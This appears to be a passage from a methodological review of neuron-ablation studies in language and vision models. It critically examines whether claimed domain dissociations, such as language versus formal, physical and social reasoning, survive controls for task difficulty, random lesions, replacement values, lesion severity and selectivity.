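Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience. Language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on separate networks in the human brain, and the team concluded that large language models divide along the same lines. They applied several of the controls described so far, and their supplement has enough detail to check some of the others.

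### The tasks and the lesions

Han and colleagues took some of their 46 tasks from existing tests of language models and wrote the rest. Eight tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs. Nine test everyday physics, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been checked against human brain activity, so assigning them to the four networks is partly a hypothesis.

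Each task consists of pairs of near-identical prompts with different correct answers. The six models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task that a model could do, Han and colleagues ranked its MLP neurons by attribution score and selected the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They then ran the other tasks with those neurons set to their values on the target task's alternative prompts (counterfactual ablation). They never tested a task with its own neurons ablated, because a drop in performance there would not show whether tasks in the same domain share neurons.

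The headline deficits are 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. Averaging the supplement's results for each model gives slightly different figures, 23.5 and 2.7 points, probably because not every model could do every task. In all six models, the deficit was larger within domains (18.2 to 26.4 points) than across them (2.1 to 3.8 points).

The results by domain are less uniform:

| Domain | Deficit from neurons chosen for other tasks in the domain | Deficit from neurons chosen for other domains | Average deficit that this domain's neurons cause in other domains |
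|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal | 32.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Social | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The reported within-domain deficit of 25.9 points depends mostly on formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and therefore accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations of source and target. Weighting the four domains' deficits by their number of combinations reproduces the reported figure. Weighting the domains equally would give 19.1 points.

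### Difficulty

The tasks are well matched for intact accuracy. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct continuation on both prompts, so guessing would score 25%. Domain averages range from 81% for physical reasoning to 85% for formal reasoning. (The supplement gives social reasoning as 83% in one place and 77% in another.) Han and colleagues then kept only the pairs that the intact model got right, so every task started at 100%.

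Keeping only solved items can retain lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance will overturn. If a model either knows both answers in a pair or guesses both, lucky guesses would make up about 7% of the retained pairs on a task with 83% accuracy, and 22% on a task that barely met the study's 60% minimum. The domain averages are too close for lucky guesses to explain much of the difference between 32.0 and 7.9 points.

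Tasks with the same starting accuracy can still differ in how easily ablation disrupts them. Formal reasoning may have the largest deficit because changing one digit is enough to change the answer, while a social question often contains several clues. The table is therefore weak evidence that formal reasoning has more specialised neurons than social reasoning. Because every task starts at 100%, accuracy also doesn't show how strongly the model preferred the right answers before ablation. Ablating neurons chosen for other domains might weaken that preference on many language questions without reversing it, and accuracy would not change. The change in log-probability would show whether the 0.4-point deficit for language understates the damage.

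Neither problem can explain the main result, because the result also holds for each domain's tasks separately. Language tasks lose 20.4 points from one group of lesions and 0.4 from another, though their difficulty is the same in both cases. Difficulty could explain differences between the table's rows, but not between its first two columns of results.

### Lesion size and severity

Differences in lesion size can't explain those columns, because every lesion within a model contains the same number of MLP neurons, but differences in lesion strength might. Neurons chosen for other domains are a demanding baseline because each set contains neurons that matter for some task, whereas most randomly drawn neurons matter for none. The sets may still be spread differently across the layers, because Han and colleagues did not match them for this.

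They report no ablation of random neurons, although AlKhamissi and colleagues included one in their study of language units. Ablating random neurons would probably do less harm than ablating neurons chosen for another domain, so the missing control does not weaken the case for a difference between domains. But it makes the small deficits hard to interpret. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons lowers accuracy in other domains by 4.1 points. This drop means the domains share some processing if ablating random neurons has almost no effect, but it is mostly general disruption if ablating them also lowers accuracy by 4 points.

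The overlap between the sets suggests that the domains do share some neurons. Han and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averages 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Since the sets are equal in size, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons, and two in different domains share about 6%. Two random sets would share 0.1%.

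Han and colleagues varied the severity of the lesion in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. These averages count the four domains equally, which is why the deficit at 0.1% is 18.3 points here and 24.0 in the per-model results:

| Share of neurons replaced | Deficit within domains | Deficit in other domains | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
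| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The ratio falls steadily as the lesion grows, but the difference in points nearly doubles, so whether larger lesions are less selective depends on which measure is used. Han and colleagues attribute the falling ratio to less specialised neurons further down the ranking. The same deficit is clearly larger at every lesion size, so the dissociation probably does not depend on a lucky choice of size, at least in this model.

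The sweep also allows a rough comparison at equal damage. Lesioning 5% of the network's neurons, chosen for other domains, lowers a domain's accuracy by 16.6 points. Lesioning only 0.05% to 0.1%, chosen for tasks in the same domain, does about as much damage, so it takes 50 to 100 times as many of the other domains' neurons to produce a similar deficit.

Han and colleagues illustrate the dissociation with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. After they zeroed the top 5% of neurons for language, the model still got the physics right, but its grammar was faulty. When they zeroed the top 5% for physical reasoning instead, its grammar was intact but its conclusions were wrong. This is only one question, and lesions of this size also substantially impair performance in other domains.

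### Replacement values

In this design, counterfactual ablation can miss neurons that the target task depends on, because the replacement values come from that same task. A neuron with the same activity on both prompts of a pair doesn't change at all. For example, a neuron chosen for arithmetic might respond in the same way to a sentence with "this" and a sentence with "these", so the ablation would hardly disturb it during the grammar task. A small deficit would then show that the neuron doesn't carry the difference between the two sentences, but grammar might still depend on it in some other way.

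Zeroing the neurons disturbs them on every task, whether or not their activity differs within a pair. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with zero and mean ablation. In the table, "own" means neurons chosen for other tasks in the same domain, and "other" means neurons chosen for other domains:

| Domain | Counterfactual, own | Counterfactual, other | Mean, own | Mean, other | Zero, own | Zero, other |
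|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Social | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The result has the same direction with all three methods, so unusual activity values are unlikely to have caused the dissociation. The size of the deficits varies, however. Counterfactual ablation does by far the most harm, as Han and colleagues expected, because it points the model to the wrong answer. When the neurons for one formal task are set to zero, the model still solves about 94% of the problems in the others. The headline figure of 25.9 points therefore measures how strongly these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, and overstates how much the model depends on them.

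The zero ablations also help test whether the domains draw on one shared resource. Zeroing language neurons lowers accuracy in the other three domains by an average of 0.7 points. Even if all of that harm fell on formal reasoning, accuracy there would drop by only about 2 points, compared with 6.2 from zeroing formal neurons. By the same reasoning, zeroing formal neurons can lower language accuracy by about 1 point at most, compared with 8.5 from zeroing language neurons. (Both limits assume that no lesion improved a domain's average score.) Each group of lesions therefore harms its own domain more than the other group does, which is a crossover.

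A single resource is therefore very unlikely to explain the dissociation between language and formal reasoning in this model. However, these are averages over many lesions, and a few extremely severe language lesions among many harmless ones could in principle produce the same pattern. Comparing individual pairs of lesions would rule that out.

The averages do not establish a crossover between physical and social reasoning. Zeroing neurons chosen for other domains lowers social accuracy by 0.8 points on average, while zeroing social neurons lowers it by 1.5. If most of the 0.8-point drop comes from the physical-reasoning neurons, zeroing those alone could lower social accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

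### Social reasoning

Social reasoning also has the weakest evidence for a dissociation in the main experiment. Ablating neurons chosen for one social task lowers accuracy on the other social tasks by 7.9 points, while ablating neurons chosen for other domains lowers it by 3.7. Han and colleagues tested each domain by shuffling the domain labels of the tasks. For social reasoning, the deficit within the domain was not significantly larger than the deficit that ablating its neurons caused in other domains (p = 0.074), or than the deficit that ablating other domains' neurons caused in social reasoning (p = 0.146). The other three domains passed both tests.

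With only nine social tasks, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In Qwen2.5-32B, the social domain passed both tests with mean and zero ablation, though the deficits were below 2 points. The tasks also include skills as varied as recognising emotions, judging whether an action is moral and working out which of two people is the boss, and it isn't obvious that one mechanism should serve them all.

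Separate evidence suggests that one kind of social reasoning relies on general mechanisms. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B answers questions about false beliefs. In a typical story, someone looks away while an object moves, and the model must say where that person thinks it is. They also wrote two tasks with the same structure but no beliefs. One concerns a photograph taken before the scene changed. The other uses Python code in which a variable either keeps a copy of an old list or reflects the changes to it.

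The researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a matched prompt and measured how much the answer shifted. The heads that signalled a mismatch between a belief and the current situation were mostly the same ones that signalled a mismatch in the photograph and code tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code.

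Sahin and colleagues then calculated how the activity of 22 of these heads changes when a photograph is out of date, and added that change to the heads during the belief task. This shifted the model's output towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The equivalent change calculated from the belief task itself shifted it by 20.9 logits. Transfer to the code task was weaker, at 36% to 39% of the effect of the change calculated from the code task itself.

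Han and colleagues place beliefs and code in different domains, so these findings are evidence against a clean boundary between the two. They don't directly contradict the ablation results, because attention heads may serve many domains while the MLP neurons specialise, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether some further processing is specific to beliefs. But the three tasks Sahin and colleagues used differ in subject and share a structure, whereas tasks from different domains in the 46-task study usually differ in both subject and structure, so that study's lesions can't show which difference matters.

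### What tasks in the same domain have in common

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which might be why they share neurons. To check this, Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They sorted the tasks into four clusters by each measure and compared the clusters with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clusters based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while those based on sentence embeddings, the best of the text measures, scored 0.39.

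They also used regression to test whether belonging to the same domain predicts shared neurons after controlling for similar wording. It did with all four similarity measures, but the size of the effect was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similar wording is therefore unlikely to explain all of the overlap, though similar meaning may explain a substantial part of it. These checks cover the overlap between sets of neurons, not the deficits from ablating them.

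Another check used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks (77%) but almost none of the others (3% to 9%). Its scores on the others are below chance because it usually prefers the same answer to both prompts in a pair. If the prompts or the scoring method created the domains, they should appear in this model too. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models, and the ratio fell to 1.6 when Han and colleagues left out the language tasks. They conclude that the domain organisation depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

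The comparison supports that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but its standardised size is 0.37, just over half of the smallest value among the large models (0.68). GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% contains 37 neurons, and the overlap between such small sets is noisy.

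The most direct follow-up, *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026), had mixed results. Li and Li trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, from scratch and applied the same scoring method to it. Before training, when the weights were random, two near-identical grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline that Li and Li derived from less similar versions of the same task. The prompts and the method can therefore produce some overlap in a network that has learned nothing.

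Four physical-reasoning tasks showed no such grouping. For nearly all of the early training that Li and Li tracked, they shared about as many neurons with tasks from other domains as with one another (a ratio of about 1.02). The model made no progress on physics during this time. This fits the view that the grouping of physical tasks in large models is learned, although Li and Li measured only overlap, in a small model.

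Even a learned grouping may not correspond to a cognitive domain. Five of the eight language tasks depend on distinguishing singular from plural. More than half of the formal tasks have numerical answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two worked examples followed by a new case to label. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer. Neurons for choosing a plural, writing a number or copying the form of a label might well rank highly there. Lesioning each group would cause large deficits in its own domain and small ones elsewhere.

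The significance tests do not rule out this possibility. Shuffling the 46 domain labels puts closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three, into different domains, so the true labels would outperform the shuffled ones even if only closely related tasks shared neurons. The clustering does not establish the number of groups either, because Han and colleagues set the number of clusters to four. A network with a dozen narrow specialisations could pass both tests.

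Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found a related problem in a pilot experiment with multiple-choice questions, where the model's activity at the last position grouped the questions by the letter the model was about to choose rather than by subject. They therefore left out the answer choices and averaged each neuron's activity over the whole question. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in any one of four academic subject areas. Zeroing the neurons most associated with a subject did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, after subtracting the damage from zeroing random neurons.

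Using the same method, Armstrong and colleagues found strong specialisation for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They infer that separate groups of neurons form only where the training data consist of different kinds of text. This could explain why formal reasoning, which uses digits and symbols, separates clearly from the other domains in the larger study, and why physical and social reasoning separate less well. It does not explain why the language tasks separate from physical and social reasoning, since all three use ordinary English sentences. They also chose neurons by activity, which can miss neurons that are active on everything but affect only some answers.

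One result supports the idea of a broad formal domain. Zeroing the 2% of neurons most selective for code lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Code and word problems look very different, so similar wording is a poor explanation for this effect, although both involve numbers.

Some of the logic problems among the 46 tasks have "yes" or "no" answers, so they could separate formal reasoning from writing numbers. If ablating neurons chosen for addition harms these problems much more than social questions, the formal domain extends beyond numerical answers. If it harms both equally and only slightly, the large formal deficit probably comes from narrower groups of neurons, such as one for arithmetic and another for code.

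## How often published dissociations survive the controls

Few studies apply as many controls as Han and colleagues did, and there seems to be no published count of how many dissociations would survive them. The closest evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 25 ablation comparisons from nine studies of models that learn from tables of data. Each comparison altered or removed a component that was supposed to carry meaning, and in 18 of them the researchers explicitly claimed that the component improved the model's predictions. To support such a claim, a control has to remove the component while preserving the remaining information, the input format, the model and the training procedure. Only one of the 18 comparisons had such a control, eleven did not, and the other six were described too vaguely to tell.

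Those comparisons did not lesion units in a trained network, and *Beyond Correctness* does not present its figures as an estimate even for its own field. For unit ablations, the only option is to collect individual cases. Each of the twelve studies compared below makes or tests a claim that damaging part of a network harms some abilities more than others, and at least one of the controls has been applied to each claim.

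The sample includes only studies with at least one control, so it favours careful work and probably understates how often controls are missing. Several of the twelve studies were designed to test a method rather than to report a dissociation, and a re-test may be easier to publish if it overturns an earlier result. The sample could therefore overstate or understate how often dissociations fail the controls. It is also incomplete, since some other studies would qualify.

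### Language, reasoning and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units in 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters and lesioned those units in ten of the models. As a control, they ablated three random sets of the same size in each model, drawn from units the localizer had not selected. They also applied two more localizers from brain imaging to ten models trained to follow instructions. The reasoning localizer contrasts hard sums with easy ones. In people, this kind of contrast activates the Multiple Demand network, a group of brain regions that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks. The social localizer contrasts ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs.

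These are the average deficits after ablating 1% of units, in percentage points, calculated from the scores published for each model:

| Units ablated | Tested on | Chosen units | Random units | Models in which the chosen units did more damage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language | Grammar and general language tests | 28.5 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 |
| Reasoning | Multiple-choice mathematics | 3.2 | 1.8 | 6 of 10 |
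| Social | Questions about people's beliefs | 4.9 | 4.8 | 7 of 10 |

Neither chance nor lesion size easily explains the language result. Ablating the chosen units did more damage than ablating random ones in every model at all four lesion sizes. In nine of the ten models, ablating the top 0.125% of units did more damage than ablating a random 1%, eight times as many.

In Gemma-2B, the average loss from ablating random units rose from 0.8 points when the lesion covered 0.5% of units to 9.5 points when it covered 1%. No other model lost more than 3 points from random lesions. One of the three random sets at 1% may have included a few vital units.

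Hanna and colleagues suspect that the language lesions caused damage in the same way. Some units in language models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and storing their values imprecisely can severely harm performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer based on differences in activity will tend to pick these outliers, and that zeroing them would cripple a model even if they had nothing to do with language. They raise a similar objection to an earlier study that identified a "core linguistic region" by zeroing parameters, and add that the study did not test whether the damage was selective.

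AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t-value, which weakens the objection that their language units may include high-activity outliers. A t-value is the difference between two conditions divided by its standard error, so multiplying a unit's activity by 20 doesn't change its t-value. Outliers could still rank highly if they responded to sentences very consistently. Removing the known outliers from the language set and repeating the lesion would show whether they matter, as would comparing the original lesion with random lesions matched for activity.

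Even if the language units passed those tests, the lesion would not be selective, because AlKhamissi and colleagues say it ruins every task posed in words. The units respond more strongly to sentences than to equations or computer code, but the researchers published no scores for the lesioned models on tasks outside language.

The paper describes its reasoning and social results as mixed, with specialised reasoning units in three of the ten models and specialised social units in four. The published scores justify even more caution, because some models were close to guessing before any lesion and so had almost no ability to lose. Three scored below 30% on the mathematics questions, where guessing would score 25%, and three scored between 48% and 52% on the belief questions, where guessing would score 50%. One of these models, LLaMA-2-13B, is among the three credited with reasoning units.

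AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a reasoning lesion to cause a larger drop on harder questions, and they name Phi-3.5-Mini as a model that shows this pattern. In raw points, however, its score fell by 14.0 on the easiest questions and only 4.6 on the hardest. Its intact score on the hardest questions was only 31.9%, so it could not fall as far. As a share of the intact score above chance, the loss was 51% on the easiest questions and 66% on the hardest, which weakly supports the prediction.

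In the same model, the social lesion lowered accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 51% to 18% and raised accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 86% to 98%. Random lesions had almost exactly the same effect. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that had lost the ability to reason about beliefs should have moved towards 50% on both kinds. The social lesion seems instead to have made the model more inclined to name an object's current location, whatever the character had seen.

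The social averages also depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In Qwen2.5-3B, random lesions lowered scores on the belief questions by 17.1 points, and the social lesion lowered them by 3.8. Without that model, the average drop would be 5.1 points for the chosen units and 3.4 for random ones.

### A re-test on sixteen models

Jamaa and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, retested the reasoning and social localizers. They used 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the top-ranked 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random sets and the lowest-ranked 1%. They scored the answers the models wrote, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

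Ablating the chosen units did not do significantly more damage than either control on any of the six benchmarks. On the three belief benchmarks, ablating the mathematics units did more damage than ablating the social units.

The re-test shows that these localizers are unreliable in general, but it doesn't show that every earlier positive case was wrong. Two of the benchmarks had results from only five models, and a paired test on five models can detect only large or very consistent differences. Five of the 11 language models came from the Qwen2.5 family, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues had also found little or no advantage for the chosen units. The re-test included only one of the three models credited with reasoning units, Phi-3.5-Mini.

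The localizers may also exclude the units they are meant to find. A unit that helps with both hard and easy sums cancels out when the two are contrasted, and the units that remain may respond to difficulty itself. If so, they might resemble the brain's Multiple Demand network, and ablating them should also harm performance on belief questions. That would explain why ablating the mathematics units did so much damage on social tasks, but not why it harmed mathematics no more than ablating random units did.

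The social localizer has a similar weakness. Contrasting stories about beliefs with stories about photographs would cancel out whatever the two have in common, including the shared attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found.

Jamaa and colleagues did not report how ablating the social units affected mathematics, so half the table of deficits is missing. The mathematics lesion may simply be the stronger of the two. They suggest broadening the localizers, for example by adding multiplication, division and logic puzzles to the mathematics localizer, and looking at units inside each layer block as well as at its output.

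### Patients' naming errors

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a language model that accepts images, and compared its picture-naming errors with those of 278 people with aphasia. Each lesion added random noise to the weights of some units in one layer. The researchers varied the layer, the share of units (10% to 100%) and the amount of noise, and ran each of the 4,000 combinations with 50 random seeds. They sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, words related in meaning and invented words. A lesion matched a patient if the counts agreed closely enough in at least six categories, with a tolerance based on how much patients' scores vary between two sessions.

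Searching 200,000 lesions for the best one for each patient produced a match for 97.8% of patients. Taking the median over the 50 seeds for each patient's best combination of layer, share and noise lowered the figure to 55.8%.

As a control, Yang and colleagues damaged the units most engaged by the naming task instead of units drawn at random from the layer. On a subset of 20 seeds, lesions to the chosen units matched 58.3% of patients and lesions to random units matched 59.4%. They conclude that the match depends on the layer, the share of units damaged and the noise, rather than on which units are damaged.

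The chosen units clearly failed this test, but they could hardly have done much better, because large chosen and random lesions share many units. A random 70% of a layer contains, on average, 70% of any chosen set, and at 100% the two lesions are identical. For the six patients whose results Yang and colleagues show in detail, the best lesions covered 30% to 90% of the layer. The matching criterion is also loose, because it allowed the number of invented words to differ by 23 out of 175 answers, when the average patient produced only 14. Comparing chosen and random lesions that cover 10% of a layer would be more informative.

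In an earlier phase with 81 patients, noise matched 81% of them, while two methods of fully silencing the units matched 56% and 54%. The two methods should be equivalent because both set the weights to zero, but one matched all seven categories for 26.5% of patients and the other for only 6.7%. Yang and colleagues used different numbers of random seeds for the two methods, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

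They also found that the kind of error depended on which layer was damaged. When early layers were heavily damaged, the model mostly gave no answer. When late layers were, it produced invented words. But average accuracy was 20% after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. They did not compare layers at equal accuracy, so the errors may differ partly because damage to early layers impaired the model more.

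### Formal and functional language

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division between formal language skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and functional ones, such as keeping track of where objects are. They found a circuit for each of ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using counterfactual ablation on the rest of the network. Each circuit was just large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task.

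They then ran every circuit on the other tasks and scored it on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with all the signals replaced. The median score was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task was run on another formal task, and 0.14 between functional tasks. When the circuit and the task were of different kinds, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. The separation was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

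These differences suggest a division into two broad systems, but all four scores are low. A circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another. The results therefore fit a collection of narrow specialisations almost as well as they fit two broad systems.

The overlap between circuits gave less support for the dissociation. The median share of connections in either circuit that appeared in both was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Every circuit included every MLP block. When Hanna and colleagues excluded everything common to all the circuits, the median overlap across all pairs of tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

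Another control tested whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones merely because both use words. Two tasks without meaningful language, symbolic arithmetic and the repetition of random word fragments, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks.

Circuit size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections and the circuit for object colours contained 3.00%. The circuits that did best on other tasks tended to be large. Hanna and colleagues compared the overlaps with those expected between random circuits, but they did not report how well random circuits of equal size perform the tasks.

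### Faces, scenes, bodies and words

The clearest dissociation among the twelve comes from a vision model. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Jacob Prince, George Alvarez and Talia Konkle trained AlexNet, an early image network, to tell photographs apart without category labels. They used a localizer to find separate groups of units that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then zeroed one group at a time and measured accuracy on 1,000 image categories, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses.

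None of the 1,000 categories is "faces", so the study used half of the test images to identify the ten categories that each lesion harmed most, and the other half to measure the damage. For the ten categories most affected by the face lesion, accuracy fell by 53.2 points after that lesion and rose by 2.4 points after the scene lesion. Lesions to the other groups of units produced similar contrasts.

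Prince and colleagues found a crossover, so they did not need to match the categories for difficulty or the lesions for size. Their results across all 1,000 categories also suggest that the dissociation does not arise because some categories are fragile. Every lesion would tend to harm fragile categories, so the deficits from different lesions would be positively correlated. The average correlation between two lesions was 0.02, and the correlation between the face and scene lesions was −0.21.

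Zeroing the same number of random units in each layer did not harm some categories much more than others. The targeted lesions did, and the categories that normally activated the targeted units most tended to lose the most accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activity and change in accuracy. Zeroing produces part of this correlation automatically, because it changes a unit's activity most on the images that activate it most, so the uneven damage is better evidence than the correlation.

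Prince and colleagues used only zero as the replacement value. This matters less here than in a language model, because the lesioned units output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often receive zeros anyway. For the face units, they also tried lesioning only the top 1% in each layer, and the correlation between activity and damage was −0.54, compared with −0.61 for the full set.

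The labels "face" and "word" for these units are less certain than the dissociation. Lesioning the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of categories whose images often include people, such as seat belts and cradles. Lesioning the word units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest that the training images may have contained too little text for the network to develop units for words alone, or that units for thin-lined objects such as insects may be a starting point for reading.

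### The outcomes by control

The table below adds seven studies from earlier sections to these five. A claim passes a control if the result held when somebody applied that control. It partly passes if the result held only in some models or tasks, shrank considerably, or was tested only against a weak version of the control. A crossover counts as passing the difficulty control. "Not tested" means the study is not known to include such a comparison for the claim.

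| Study and claim | Difficulty | Random or size-matched units | Replacement method | Severity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues: language units | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Passed | Failed |
| Jamaa and colleagues: reasoning and social units | Not tested | Failed | Not tested | Not tested | Failed |
| Yang and colleagues: naming errors | Not tested | Failed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Not tested |
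| Hanna and colleagues: formal and functional language | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly passed |
| Prince and colleagues: faces, scenes, bodies and words | Passed | Passed | Not tested | Partly passed | Passed |
| Miao and Dobs: faces and objects | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly passed |
| Huang: copying heads | Not tested | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Partly passed |
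| Kryvosheieva and colleagues: grammatical agreement | Not tested | Passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Not tested |
| Guest and colleagues: animals and artefacts | Failed | Not tested | Failed | Passed | Not tested |
| *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*: attention and feed-forward lesions | Not tested | Passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Partly passed |
| Li and Subramani: six tasks | Not tested | Passed | Passed | Passed | Partly passed |
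| Han and colleagues: four domains | Passed | Partly passed | Passed | Passed | Partly passed |

Some of these marks are debatable. AlKhamissi and colleagues' result fails on selectivity, but that mark is based on their own account rather than on published scores. Guest and colleagues damaged their networks at random, so they had no chosen units to compare with a baseline. Their result fails on difficulty because changing the number of features per animal changed which category was more impaired, and on replacement method because changing the type of damage did too.

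Counting the marks in each column gives these totals:

| Control | Passed | Partly passed | Failed | Not tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Difficulty | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Random or size-matched units | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Replacement method | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Severity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Selectivity | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 6 | 25 |

Missing controls are four times as common as failed ones. Of the 35 controls that were applied, the claims passed 15 (43%) outright. Including partial passes, where a result held in some models but not others, raises the rate to 83%, so any single survival rate depends mostly on how one counts them.

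Studies omit the control for difficulty most often. Even *Artificial Aphasias*, which lists nine checks on its main contrast, has none for difficulty. Only Han and colleagues have a result in every column, and they pass outright in three. A missing control matters more in some studies than in others. Testing another replacement value would probably change little for Prince and colleagues, whose units are often at zero anyway, but it could change a lot for the language units, where outliers remain a possible explanation.

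The columns for random units and selectivity differ most. Of the nine studies with a result for each, six pass outright against random units and only one passes outright on selectivity. Researchers can usually show that their chosen units matter more than random ones, but have much more trouble showing that those units matter for one task in particular, as with Huang's copying heads in GPT-2 small.

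For language models, the main way to measure selectivity better is to run the lesioned network on more tasks. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) is not in the table because it argues that two social abilities share mechanisms, not that they dissociate. But its lesion experiments, in 13 models, also include analogies and object tracking, the kind of unrelated tasks that most of the twelve studies could have added.
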